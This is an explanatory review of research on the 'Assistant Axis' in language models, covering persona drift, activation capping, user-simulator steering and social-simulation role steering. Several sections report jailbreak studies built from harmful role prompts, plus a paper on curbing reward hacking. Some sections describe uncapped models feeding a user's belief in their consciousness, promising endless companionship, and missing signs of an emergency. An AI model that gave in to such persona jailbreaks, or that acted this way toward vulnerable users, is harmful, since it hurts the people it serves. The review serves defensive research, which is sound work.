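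Later components varied more between models. The second seemed to run from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager, in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic roles in Gemma. It took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama to explain 70% of the variation among roles, so roles differ most in whether they resemble the assistant, but they also differ in several other ways.

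### Computing the Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis comes from a subtraction, not from PCA:

Assistant Axis = (mean default activation) − (mean of the fully role-playing vectors)

If the default assistant in the example is (7, 5), the axis is (7, 5) − (3, 2) = (4, 3). Its cosine similarity with the first component is 4/5, or 0.8. In the three real models, the similarity was above 0.71 at the middle layer. Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis by subtraction because the first component may represent something else in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, it did not clearly separate the default assistant from other roles.

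The component shared by Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' six role vectors is a similar quantity with the opposite sign. Its weak effect on Qwen makes sense if it tracks how far a model is from its default but not which role the model has taken on.

The axis probably also tracks whether the model calls itself an AI, since the fully role-playing vectors include only answers that never do so. But the axis also affects models without chat training. The researchers used the axis from chat models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which have learned only to continue text. The steered base models more often completed openings such as "My job is to" with supportive work, such as that of a therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose. Chat training therefore seems to build the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the base model had already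 learned.

### Steering away from the assistant and towards it

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by adding it to the models' activations at a middle layer, at every token. They prompted the models to play 50 roles near the assistant end of the axis, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked them questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, the models usually took on these roles but still called themselves AIs.

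Steering Qwen, Gemma and Llama away from the assistant role made them more likely to claim another identity. When prompted to be a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen. With some steering, it gave its name as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With more steering, it gave its name as C-17 and wrote that it prayed to "the god of the code". Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life, Gemma more often claimed nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally. Under the strongest steering, Gemma and Llama wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

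Steering the models in the other direction along the axis made them resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around their safety training. The researchers tested 1,100 pairs of prompts, each combining a role prompt that assigns a harmful character with a question that invites a harmful answer. The pairs covered 44 categories of harm. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. When asked the same questions without the assigned character, they did so only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

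Steering towards the assistant significantly cut the rate of harmful answers. Outright refusals rose only slightly, and most steered models engaged with the question but redirected it to something harmless. Some of these answers read as if the model had lost track of the question. When asked in a criminal role how to avoid detection, steered Qwen gave general advice on protecting one's own systems. A model that became vaguer would also give fewer harmful answers, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the model is functioning well as an assistant again. Lu and colleagues report no random-direction control that would separate a return to the assistant role from a loss of specificity.

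### Which conversations cause drift

Few users try to change a chatbot's character, so the researchers also looked for drift in more ordinary conversations. Three models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) took turns simulating the user. The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects and gave the tested model no system prompt.

Coding conversations and most writing conversations kept all three models close to the assistant end. Gemma drifted in some writing conversations, probably when the user asked for a particular creative voice. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI moved all three models away from the assistant end, regardless of which model simulated the user. The philosophical conversations had the larger effect in Llama.

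These conversations may exaggerate how much drift real users cause. Lu and colleagues instructed the simulated user to evoke "interesting persona behavior", which people who want help with a thesis or a difficult parent aren't trying to do. The researchers had people check the transcripts for naturalness, but they say a study with human users is still needed.

The latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis well. The researchers turned about 15,000 user messages into embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning, and fitted a regression to predict the position of the next answer. The regression's R², the share of variation in position it explained, was 0.53 to 0.77. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the model near the assistant role. Emotional disclosures, pressure to reflect on its nature and demands that it describe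 its own experience moved it away.

The same embeddings explained only about 10% of the change in position from one answer to the next. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. If they are right, much of what looks like gradual drift is the model responding to messages that have become more intense. Some of the high R² must also come from differences between subjects, since a coding question and a confession are easy to tell apart. It is less clear how well the messages predict small movements within a single conversation.

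The coding result may be compatible with the drift that Ding and colleagues found in long coding sessions. Lu and colleagues read the activations while the model was answering coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues found the drift mainly in answers about identity and manner. A long coding session could change how the model talks about itself without affecting its coding answers. Such sessions can also run far longer than 15 turns of chat.

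### How closely position on the axis predicts harm

A model can leave its default role without doing anything wrong. To measure how leaving the role relates to giving harmful answers, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and recorded each answer's position on the axis. They then continued every conversation with each of 440 harmful questions and counted how often the model gave a harmful answer.

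Position and harm were moderately correlated, at 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Farther away, harm depended a lot on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

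A model's position on the axis is therefore more useful for ruling out harmful behavior than for detecting it. An alarm that went off whenever a model moved far from the assistant role would also go off for harmless roles, such as angels, poets and some ghosts. The role prompt affects both position and harm, so the correlation between them can't show that moving a model back along the axis would make it safer. Testing that requires intervening on the model's position directly.

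### How activation capping works

Adding the axis at a fixed strength pushes every token, including those that are already well within the assistant's normal range. Activation capping changes only the tokens that fall below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h,v⟩ is the component of h along the axis. Suppose the threshold is 5.

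- If the projection is 2, then ⟨h,v⟩ − τ is −3. The smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the rule subtracts −3v, which means it adds 3v. The new projection is 2 + 3⟨v,v⟩. Because v has length 1, ⟨v,v⟩ is 1, and the result is 5.
- If the projection is 7, then ⟨h,v⟩ − τ is 2. The smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes and the projection stays at 7.

In general, writing p for the projection before the change, the new projection is

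p − min(p − τ, 0) = max(p, τ)

The rule's result depends on the length of v. If v had length 2, ⟨v,v⟩ would be 4, and the same rule would raise a projection of 2 to 14.

Despite its name, this kind of capping sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses clearer terms. It calls a rule with the result max(p, τ) a floor, for content that should be present, and one with the result min(p, τ) a cap, for content that should not. Compared with simple addition, the floor acts as follows:

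| Projection before | After adding 3v | With a floor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 |

Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, probably because later layers can push the activations back down after a single intervention. They computed a separate axis for each layer and tried layer ranges of different widths and depths. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

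The researchers tried setting the threshold at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections from 912,000 answers. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It is also close to the projection of the default assistant's average answer, so many ordinary answers must fall below it. Capping therefore also affects a model that hasn't moved far from its assistant role.

The default assistant's low rank is odd, since it lies near the top of the axis when compared with the roles alone. The 912,000 answers also include a parallel set on 240 character traits, such as calm and methodical, which could explain the low rank by raising the whole distribution.

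### Fewer harmful answers at little measured cost

With these settings, capping cut the rate of harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. This reduction is relative, so starting rates of 65% to 89% would fall to roughly 26% to 35%, still many times the rate without an assigned character. Lu and colleagues report no capping results for Gemma.

Performance on four benchmarks hardly changed, and under some settings it rose slightly:

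| Benchmark | What it tests | Problems used |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 1,400 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

Including EQ-Bench makes sense, because a floor that made a model more businesslike might also make it worse at reading emotions. However, none of the four tests involves playing a character or writing fiction, where the floor would be most likely to hurt performance.

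The researchers compared many combinations of layers and thresholds and do not describe a separate set of jailbreaks for the final test. Some of the reduction in harm may come from choosing the settings that did best on the same prompts, though with 1,100 prompts luck alone couldn't produce a drop this large. Capping along the first principal component reduced harm less, so the exact direction seems to matter.

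### Conversations with and without capping

In one of four longer conversations used to show the effect of capping, a jailbreak assigned Qwen the role of a criminal broker. Without capping, Qwen complied with several unethical requests. Ordinary requests for explanations then moved its activations back into the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. With capping, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

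In the second conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and said relatives were worried. Uncapped Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it discussed AI consciousness cautiously and didn't encourage the belief. In the other two conversations, users became more isolated and more dependent on the chatbot. Uncapped Qwen promised to be with the user forever, and uncapped Llama endorsed a message it should have treated as an emergency. When capped, both models encouraged contact with other people, and Llama recognised signs of serious distress.

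These are serious failures, and the capped answers are clearly better. But the evidence comes from only four conversations, which the researchers also used to check their choice of settings. They replayed the same user messages, so the user never reacted to the capped answers. A person who got a more careful reply might have calmed down or pressed harder. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies were the best way to treat someone at risk.

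### Replications and adaptations

The closest thing to a replication covers the axis and steering but not capping. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Its cosine similarity with the published axis was 0.964, about the same as between two runs of their own method, so the direction evidently doesn't depend on all 275 roles.

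Yoo and colleagues then translated the prompts and built an axis in each of 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and averaged 0.743. Noise explains only part of the difference from English, since the axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 to each other. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less similar to the English one. Chinese was an exception, at 0.621 despite its abundance of text, and they suggest that Qwen's Chinese training may have given the assistant an extra component in that language. No native speakers checked the translations.

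Steering worked across nine of these languages. On a jailbreak that assigns an amoral character, Qwen gave clear harmful help in 51.1% of answers without steering, 22.9% when steered towards the assistant and 57.7% when steered away. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one made little difference, raising the harmful rate by a further 2.1 percentage points on average when steering away from the assistant.

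The English threshold transferred much less well to other languages. Yoo and colleagues compared the model's default state in each language with the thresholds for layers 46 to 53, and only the English default was above them. In all 30 other languages, capping would raise the activations of a model answering as itself, and by more in languages with less text. They did not run the capped model, so it is unclear whether this would make its answers safer, worse or just different. A developer with users in several languages would at least need a separate threshold for each.

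Other researchers have adapted capping for new purposes but have not repeated the original test. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* applies it while a model reasons to reduce reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. Stricter thresholds had a stronger effect but interfered with more of the reasoning. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sets a floor on the activation's cosine similarity to a direction for coherent English. The threshold lies between the typical values for a model describing a concept and for one acting it out. Setting it this way may be better than using a percentile of mixed answers.

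Ding and colleagues tried to reverse drift in Qwen3-32B using addition at one layer. The activations returned towards normal but the answers did not, which counts against relying on the axis alone. Lu and colleagues instead capped activations at eight layers of the same model, so this result is not a failed replication of capping.

### What a role keeps of the assistant

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found that much of the assistant remains when the model takes on a role, even though the axis places the assistant and the average role at opposite ends. They used sparse-autoencoder features to study Gemma 3 4B when it answered as itself, when it had one of four roles (a janitor called Jamy, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy), and when it wrote a story about a character.

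The researchers collected 42,500 short answers, most of them to emotional messages. They kept features that appeared often, differed between settings and had a consistent effect when used for steering. The number of features that two settings had in common was:

| Settings compared | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and role | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Assistant and story | 1 | 7 | 4 |
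| Role and story | 7 | 14 | 7 |

A feature for validating the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of answers from the assistant and from every role, including the dog. A feature for being an artificial system or language model was active in 47% to 98.9% of answers, depending on the role. Later layers added features specific to the character, such as a teaching feature for Jane. A role thus seems to add a character to the assistant without fully replacing it, while a character in a story shares very little with the assistant.

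Steering gave further support. When Danilov and colleagues strengthened certain early features, the model dropped its character and commented as an assistant on how it would play the part, even after it had already answered in character. None of the 150 random directions they tried had this effect. The first experiments on the axis lacked this kind of control, although these results concern different directions in a smaller model.

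They also found two features that separate speaking as a character from describing one, and named the state of speaking as a character Immersive Simulation Mode. One feature was active in 4.3% of the assistant's answers, 45% of Jane's and at least 97.5% of those from the other three roles. Jane may need less immersion because she is a teacher, and a teacher's manner is already close to the assistant's. The same may be true of lawyers and code reviewers.

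Emotional messages sometimes trigger this mode in the default assistant. The feature was active in 23% of its answers when users expressed stress and 16.2% when they expressed anger, and some of those answers included stage directions or theatrical language. In ten-turn conversations that began with emotional messages, Gemma entered the mode immediately. Llama 3.1 8B showed no sign of it at first but reached the level typical of its assigned roles by the fourth turn. Neither model entered the mode in neutral conversations.

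This result, from a different method and smaller models, matches the drift that Lu and colleagues saw in therapy-like conversations. But Llama's delay complicates their conclusion about the latest message. The simulated user kept the same emotional tone from the start, so if only the latest message mattered, Llama should have drifted on the first turn. Earlier turns may have built up the effect, or the user's messages may have become stronger. Danilov and colleagues treat their study, which had 12 emotional and 12 neutral conversations per model, as a pilot.

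### Whether one axis can describe a good assistant

The Assistant Axis describes the default assistant, whose quality is limited by its training. Gemma's default was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and educational, and Llama's to patient and diplomatic. If a model flatters its users by default, the average used to derive the axis includes that flattery, and holding the model near that average would not remove it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a related view that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which a model fills in with patterns from its training.

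A single number also can't represent qualities that vary independently. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) breaks empathy into three components, each with its own direction. One change raised one component in all three models tested but lowered another in two of them. When a model took on a persona, only about 3% of the shift in activations lay in the space spanned by these three directions. Two answers could therefore have the same position on the Assistant Axis even if one is much kinder than the other.

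Together, the main components of the role map explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations when the models answered ordinary chat messages. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the answer. But Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the activations may not encode some of the assistant's character linearly, and that some may be stored in the weights without appearing in the activations.

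Steering with a direction found in the assistant does not necessarily make a model more like an assistant. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a direction to track the default assistant's preferences between tasks. Adding it shifted the choices of every persona tested, which fits the idea of a shared core. But on open-ended prompts, it seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. Steering towards the Assistant Axis, a different direction, reduced harm, but the persona results are a reason to test any such direction on hostile characters as well as on the default assistant.

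### The cost for users who want another character

Many people want a chatbot to play a role other than assistant, such as a villain in a game, a blunt critic or a grieving character for an actor to rehearse with. These roles lie far from the assistant end, so the floor would often act on them. Lu and colleagues show a capped model accepting a role, but they did not measure how well capped models play characters. How much these users would lose is therefore unknown, and the four benchmarks don't help to estimate it.

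Such users already see their characters drift towards the model's default manner, the opposite of the drift that capping addresses. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested sarcastic and cold characters, assigned by prompt, in long conversations with GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models. The sarcastic character became less hostile, especially in GPT and DeepSeek, and the cold one became warmer in all three. Both moved towards each model's usual manner, and a floor on the Assistant Axis would probably strengthen that shift.

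A developer could turn capping off when a user openly asks for fiction, but jailbreaks are often disguised as fiction. A lower threshold would leave more room for other characters and still catch the most extreme drift, but it would stop fewer harmful answers. No threshold on a single axis can allow the angel and still stop the demon.

The floor probably does little harm when the assigned role is a code reviewer or a lawyer, since both are close to the assistant end. For the same reason, it does little to keep the model in either role. A reviewer that starts rewriting the code is still behaving like a helpful assistant, so it could overstep its role without falling below the threshold.

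The capping formula works with any direction, and *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) has reused the published role vectors to counter flattery. A developer could set a minimum activation along a lawyer vector instead of the Assistant Axis. This would help only in a model where the vector controls the answers. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' lawyer vector had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

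## Suppressing the assistant role to simulate a human user

The assistant role interferes when a developer needs a model to play a human user. A model trained to be helpful tends to play a customer who is polite, well organised and very patient, even when its role prompt asks for something else. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a steering vector that pushes a model away from the assistant role and towards the user role. The vector made single messages look much more like those of real users, but it was far less successful at making the model imitate particular people.

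### How simulated users inflate an agent's score

Developers have to test a customer-service agent in conversation, because it needs to ask for missing details and handle the customer's reactions. Hiring people to play the customers is expensive. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid about $10,000 to collect 909 conversations with tutoring and writing assistants, and they reported that simulated users cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation. Many benchmarks therefore have a second language model play the customer.

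One of these benchmarks is τ-bench, which covers airline bookings and online shopping. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced its simulated customer with 451 people and kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers gave more details at the start and complained less than people did. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

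Simulation can overstate or understate an agent's success. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, grouped 18 shopping tasks by how often an agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation. Part of the second gap comes from selection, because the success rate on tasks chosen for having no successes can't fall. The participants in both studies were acting out written instructions, and customers with their own money at stake might be more persistent or less patient.

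A model prompted to play a human user can slip back into acting as an assistant, a tendency researchers call assistant bias. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. Someone who had asked because they didn't know would have no answer to give, but GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer about 61% of the time.

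### Deriving the user role vector

Jeong and colleagues took 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, 30 from each of 24 categories such as programming, translation and cooking. They had Qwen 3.5 9B, the model they planned to steer, write one paragraph reflecting on each conversation as the user and another as the assistant. They did this with three differently worded prompts, for a total of six reflections per conversation. GPT-5 Mini checked whether each reflection represented the right role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.

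They recorded the activation at the first token of each remaining reflection and averaged the differences:

v = average over conversations d of [h(d, user) − h(d, assistant)]

Both reflections concern the same conversation, so its topic contributes about equally to both activations and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Comparing users' actual messages with assistants' actual messages would not work as well, because a one-line question and a page of code differ in many ways besides who wrote them.

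The reflections don't sound much like users. In one conversation, a person asked for a message congratulating a graduate. The reflection, written from that person's point of view, used polished prose to praise the message for balancing pride in past achievements with excitement about the future. So the vector probably didn't pick up short, casual writing from the reflections. If it produces such writing, the model must already associate it with users.

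To steer, Jeong and colleagues scale the vector to the size of the activation at each token:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation. If h = (3, 4), its length is 5. With a strength α of 0.3 and v = (1, 0), the formula adds 1.5 to the first number and gives (4.5, 4). If h = (6, 8), the length doubles to 10 and the formula adds 3. The change is always 30% of the activation's length, whereas a fixed change would be large for some tokens and trivial for others.

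### Shorter and more casual requests

In the first test, Qwen wrote a request to an assistant for each of 100 goals, such as assembling flat-pack furniture. Its prompt did not mention a human user. GPT-5 Mini scored the requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how gradually they revealed information. Steering worked best at layers 11 to 13. These are the results at layer 11:

| Steering | Brevity | Informality | Gradual information | Mean |
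|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the user (α = 0.3) | 3.52 | 3.66 | 4.12 | 3.76 |
| None | 1.66 | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.51 |
| Towards the assistant (α = 0.3) | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.05 |

In its furniture request, the unsteered model told the assistant to review the manual, organise the parts and make sure the result was secure. The steered model began "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture" and asked for guidance. Steering at layers 11 to 13 also worked better than prompting an unsteered model for a message that a real person would send, although that prompt was very basic.

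The mean of 3.76 may be slightly high, since other runs at the same layer and strength gave about 3.4. The improvement is still convincing. Thirty people rated 200 of the requests, and their average score rose from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 at the highest strength. Steering in opposite directions also had opposite effects, which general damage to the activations would be unlikely to produce. But this doesn't show that the vector represents the whole user role, because a vector for short, casual writing would also have opposite effects when reversed.

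Some of the brevity came from copying. At a strength of 0.1, 29.5% of a request's words matched the goal's wording in the same order, and at 0.3, 62.5% did. Real users seem to copy much less. Naous and colleagues found that users' messages overlapped by only 1.68% with summaries of what those users wanted, compared with 7.68% when GPT-4o played the user. The two studies measured overlap differently, but a simulated user that repeats its instructions is less realistic than its brevity score suggests.

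The strength at which steering starts to degrade the text also depends on the model. Steering made Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 3.3 8B more user-like too, but at a strength of 0.3 both sometimes produced repeated words and meaningless text.

### Leaving a conversation

Real users often give up when an assistant fails them. A simulated user that never gives up may eventually succeed at a task that a real user would have abandoned. To test whether the vector helps, Jeong and colleagues used 735 real conversations that each ended after eight turns. After every turn, Qwen predicted whether the user would continue or leave.

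| Steering strength | Share of conversations abandoned | Exact turn predicted | Average error in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4% | 4.4% | 4.14 |
| 0.1 | 52.2% | 5.4% | 3.94 |
| 0.2 | 55.8% | 5.9% | 3.89 |
| 0.3 | 66.8% | 4.4% | 4.28 |

Steering made the model predict leaving more often. Every real user stayed for eight turns, so nearly all of the additional predicted departures were too early. At the highest strength, the model predicted leaving after the first turn in about 15% of conversations. Choosing one of the eight turns at random would have been right 12.5% of the time, so the model was poor at predicting when people would leave, with or without steering.

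It also became worse at distinguishing good conversations from bad ones. Strong steering raised the predicted rate of leaving from 51.8% to 68.5% in conversations where the assistant had failed in some way, and from 27.0% to 56.0% in those where users got what they wanted. The vector seems to have made the model predict impatience in general, whereas a realistic user becomes impatient because something has gone wrong.

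### Imitating real mathematics students

Jeong and colleagues tested full conversations using the mathematics tutoring part of SimulatorArena. Qwen played a confused student, and a judge compared each conversation with a real student's conversation about the same problem. The judge scored writing style and interaction style from 1 to 5 and averaged the two.

| Method | Writing | Interaction | Overall |
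|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role prompt | 2.10 | 3.13 | 2.61 |
| Basic role prompt, steering at 0.3 | 2.33 | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Reasoning first | 2.10 | 3.03 | 2.57 |
| Reasoning first, typical message length given | 2.53 | 3.23 | 2.88 |
| Reasoning first, detailed profile and length given | 3.39 | 3.61 | 3.50 |

Steering raised the overall score by 0.12, and all of that gain came from writing style. Including the real student's message length in the prompt raised the score by 0.31, and adding a full profile raised it by 0.93.

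The comparison favours the profile, because GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation that the judge used as the standard. A profile might describe a student who gives minimal answers and asks for reassurance at nearly every step, and the judge scored many of the same features. A developer simulating new students would have no earlier conversation to draw on, so a profile would probably help less. The vector had no information about the individual student, so a gain in writing style alone is about what one would expect.

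The researchers also counted how often the students' messages showed four kinds of behaviour:

| | Doubt | Misunderstanding | Mistake | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 33.7% | 21.5% | 9.7% | 37.1% |
| Qwen, no steering | 39.4% | 3.6% | 12.7% | 75.1% |
| Qwen, steering at 0.2 | 45.7% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 77.3% |
| Qwen, steering at 0.3 | 57.2% | 18.9% | 24.7% | 73.2% |

Unsteered Qwen almost never misunderstood the tutor, and strong steering brought its rate of misunderstanding close to that of real students. But the same steering pushed doubt and mistakes far above the real rates and barely changed the excess of questions. No single steering strength could have corrected all four behaviors, because they started at different distances from the real rates and responded differently to the vector.

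Prompting can cause a similar problem. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini a prompt describing how real customers differ from simulated ones. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

### Why the general role can override the individual one

Jeong and colleagues then steered models that already had a student's profile. When the profile described the student's writing style, overall similarity to the real student fell from 3.49 without steering to 3.20 at a steering strength of 0.3. When it described interaction style, similarity rose from 3.19 without steering to 3.24 at 0.1, then fell to 2.97 at 0.3. In a separate comparison, a judge ranked four versions of each conversation by how clearly they showed a given feature of the profile. The most strongly steered version came last in 38% to 39% of rankings, compared with the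 25% expected by chance.

This is partly because the researchers built the vector by averaging over 720 conversations, which keeps what users have in common and cancels out their differences. The vector therefore represents a typical user, who writes briefly and casually. When the profile describes a student who writes long, careful messages, the vector counteracts the prompt.

A vector can also make a profile less distinct without contradicting it. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks the general user role and the second tracks an individual trait, such as confidence. A confident student has the activation (4, 3) and an anxious one has (4, −3). Both activations have length 5, so steering at 0.3 of that length adds 1.5 to the first number and gives (5.5, 3) and (5.5, −3). The second numbers haven't changed, but the model rescales activations before each computation. After rescaling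 to length 1, the students' confidence values differ by 1.2 without steering and by only about 0.96 with it, because the general role now makes up a larger share of each activation.

This is an illustration, and the experiments don't show how much each cause contributes. Very short messages also leave less room to show a personality. Jeong and colleagues suggest looking for separate directions for specific behaviours. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' results with occupations are consistent with this, since most of the steering effect on Qwen came from the part of each role's vector that the other roles did not share.

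### Using the direction as a measurement

The vector may be more useful for checking a simulated user than for steering one. Jeong and colleagues measured the average component of the simulated student's activations along the user direction in 3,150 unsteered tutoring conversations, produced with seven prompts. Its correlation with overall similarity to the real student was 0.43. Shorter messages tend to score higher on both measures, and controlling for length reduced the correlation to 0.31.

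The component therefore explains about 18% of the variation in similarity, or 10% after accounting for length. It tracked writing style (0.52) much more closely than interaction style (0.20). It could help a developer spot a group of conversations that sound too much like an assistant, but it is a poor guide to whether any one conversation is realistic.

The measure is unreliable for choosing between prompts, too. In another set of conversations, on subjects from online shopping to medicine, a full personal profile gave a lower average component (−1.78) than a prompt with only the user's goal (−1.69). Yet profiles had produced by far the most realistic students in the tutoring test. A detailed description of how one person writes may move the model away from the typical user because it succeeds in making the model write like that person.

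In the same conversations, the component fell over successive turns with all four prompts. This looks like role drift, but real people's messages may also change over a conversation, for example when they stop asking questions and start discussing details. Measuring the same component on the real users' messages would show how much of the decline comes from the simulation. The researchers did not make this comparison or test whether steering would stop the decline.

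### Training a model on real users' messages

Naous and colleagues avoided the assistant role by training a model to be a user from the start. They took the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has had no training as an assistant, and trained it on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, learned to produce the user's next message instead of the assistant's, given a short summary of what the user wanted. It also learned to output a special marker when the user had left.

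Training with that marker taught UserLM-8b when to leave a conversation, which the steering vector could not do. On a score that combines leaving at the right time with not leaving at the wrong one, UserLM-8b reached 63.5 out of 100, while chat models prompted to play users scored between 1 and 15. It also kept to the user role in 94% of the multiple-choice tests in which GPT-4o often supplied the answer. Versions trained from chat models predicted real users' messages less well than the version trained from a base model. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, likewise argues that many failures of simulated users come from asking an assistant to play a user, and that base models are a better starting point.

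In mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 57.4% as the assistant when UserLM-8b played the user, compared with 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score a more realistic estimate of the assistant's performance, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, because an incompetent user also makes an assistant fail. UserLM-8b revealed only about 76% of the information needed for the tasks, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands of its own.

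Zhou, Sun and colleagues' tests support that doubt. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 out of 100 for resemblance to real customers, while the best prompted chat model scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The researchers attribute the low success rates of agents that dealt with it to its trouble following complicated instructions. UserLM-8b learned from general chatbot conversations, so an airline booking with many conditions may be too different from what it was trained on.

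Newer training has improved on this. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), UserLM-2.0 produced valid simulations 46.2% of the time, compared with 13.0% for UserLM-8b, although real conversations still scored 28.2 points higher on naturalness. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tests whether trained models criticise an assistant at the points where real users did, which is close to the sense of timing that steering failed to provide.

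Jeong and colleagues compared steering with prompts but not with trained user models, and they did not measure whether a steered customer brings an agent's success rate closer to its rate with real people. Steering needs 720 conversations and no training, whereas training UserLM-8b took 227 hours on four graphics processors. But UserLM-8b also imitates users in general, and Naous and colleagues leave models of particular groups to future work. A developer who needs to simulate a specific person, such as an anxious student, still has to rely mostly on a detailed prompt.

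## Giving simulated people their roles by steering

A simulated customer stands in for one user in a product test. Social scientists also simulate populations, using language models to play voters, neighbours or traders who react to one another. Steering can give each agent a role, but researchers need to check that the agent has adopted the role, and that the role affects its decisions as well as its speech.

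### Why simulated populations need checking

Agents in older social simulations followed fixed rules, such as moving house when too few neighbours resembled them. An agent that runs on a language model can react to any situation a researcher describes in words. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) list low cost and the chance to pilot an experiment before running it on people among the advantages of such agents. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) uses them to study conflict between groups and tests a steering vector for hostility, which is a trait, not a role.

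*Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) describes two known faults that simulated people can have, both hard to see. One is flattening, in which a model gives every member of a group the same typical answer. The other is misportrayal, in which the model answers as outsiders imagine the group would.

Such faults are easier to find before the agents start talking to each other. Suppose a researcher simulates a town meeting about rents, and the agent playing a tenant talks like a housing ministry official. The other agents respond to its arguments, and the final vote may look like a real consensus. The researcher can't tell from the vote alone that one agent never played its role.

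### Screening 275 roles

Song, Parwani and colleagues (2026), in *Role Steering of Language Models for Social Simulations*, propose testing each role on its own first:

1. Write a profile of the role.
2. Extract a steering vector for it.
3. Steer the model at four different strengths.
4. Have an LLM judge rate how well the answers fit the profile.
5. Pass or flag each combination of role and strength.

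They tried this on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used 275 roles, the same number as in Lu and colleagues' inventory, and 228 questions that don't favour any particular role. With four strengths per role, there were 1,100 combinations of role and strength to pass or flag.

Steering with the role vectors produced a mean overall score of 63.2, compared with 41.1 for a control that steered along the Assistant Axis. The model's vocabulary stayed varied with the role vectors, but with the control it narrowed sharply at higher steering strengths.

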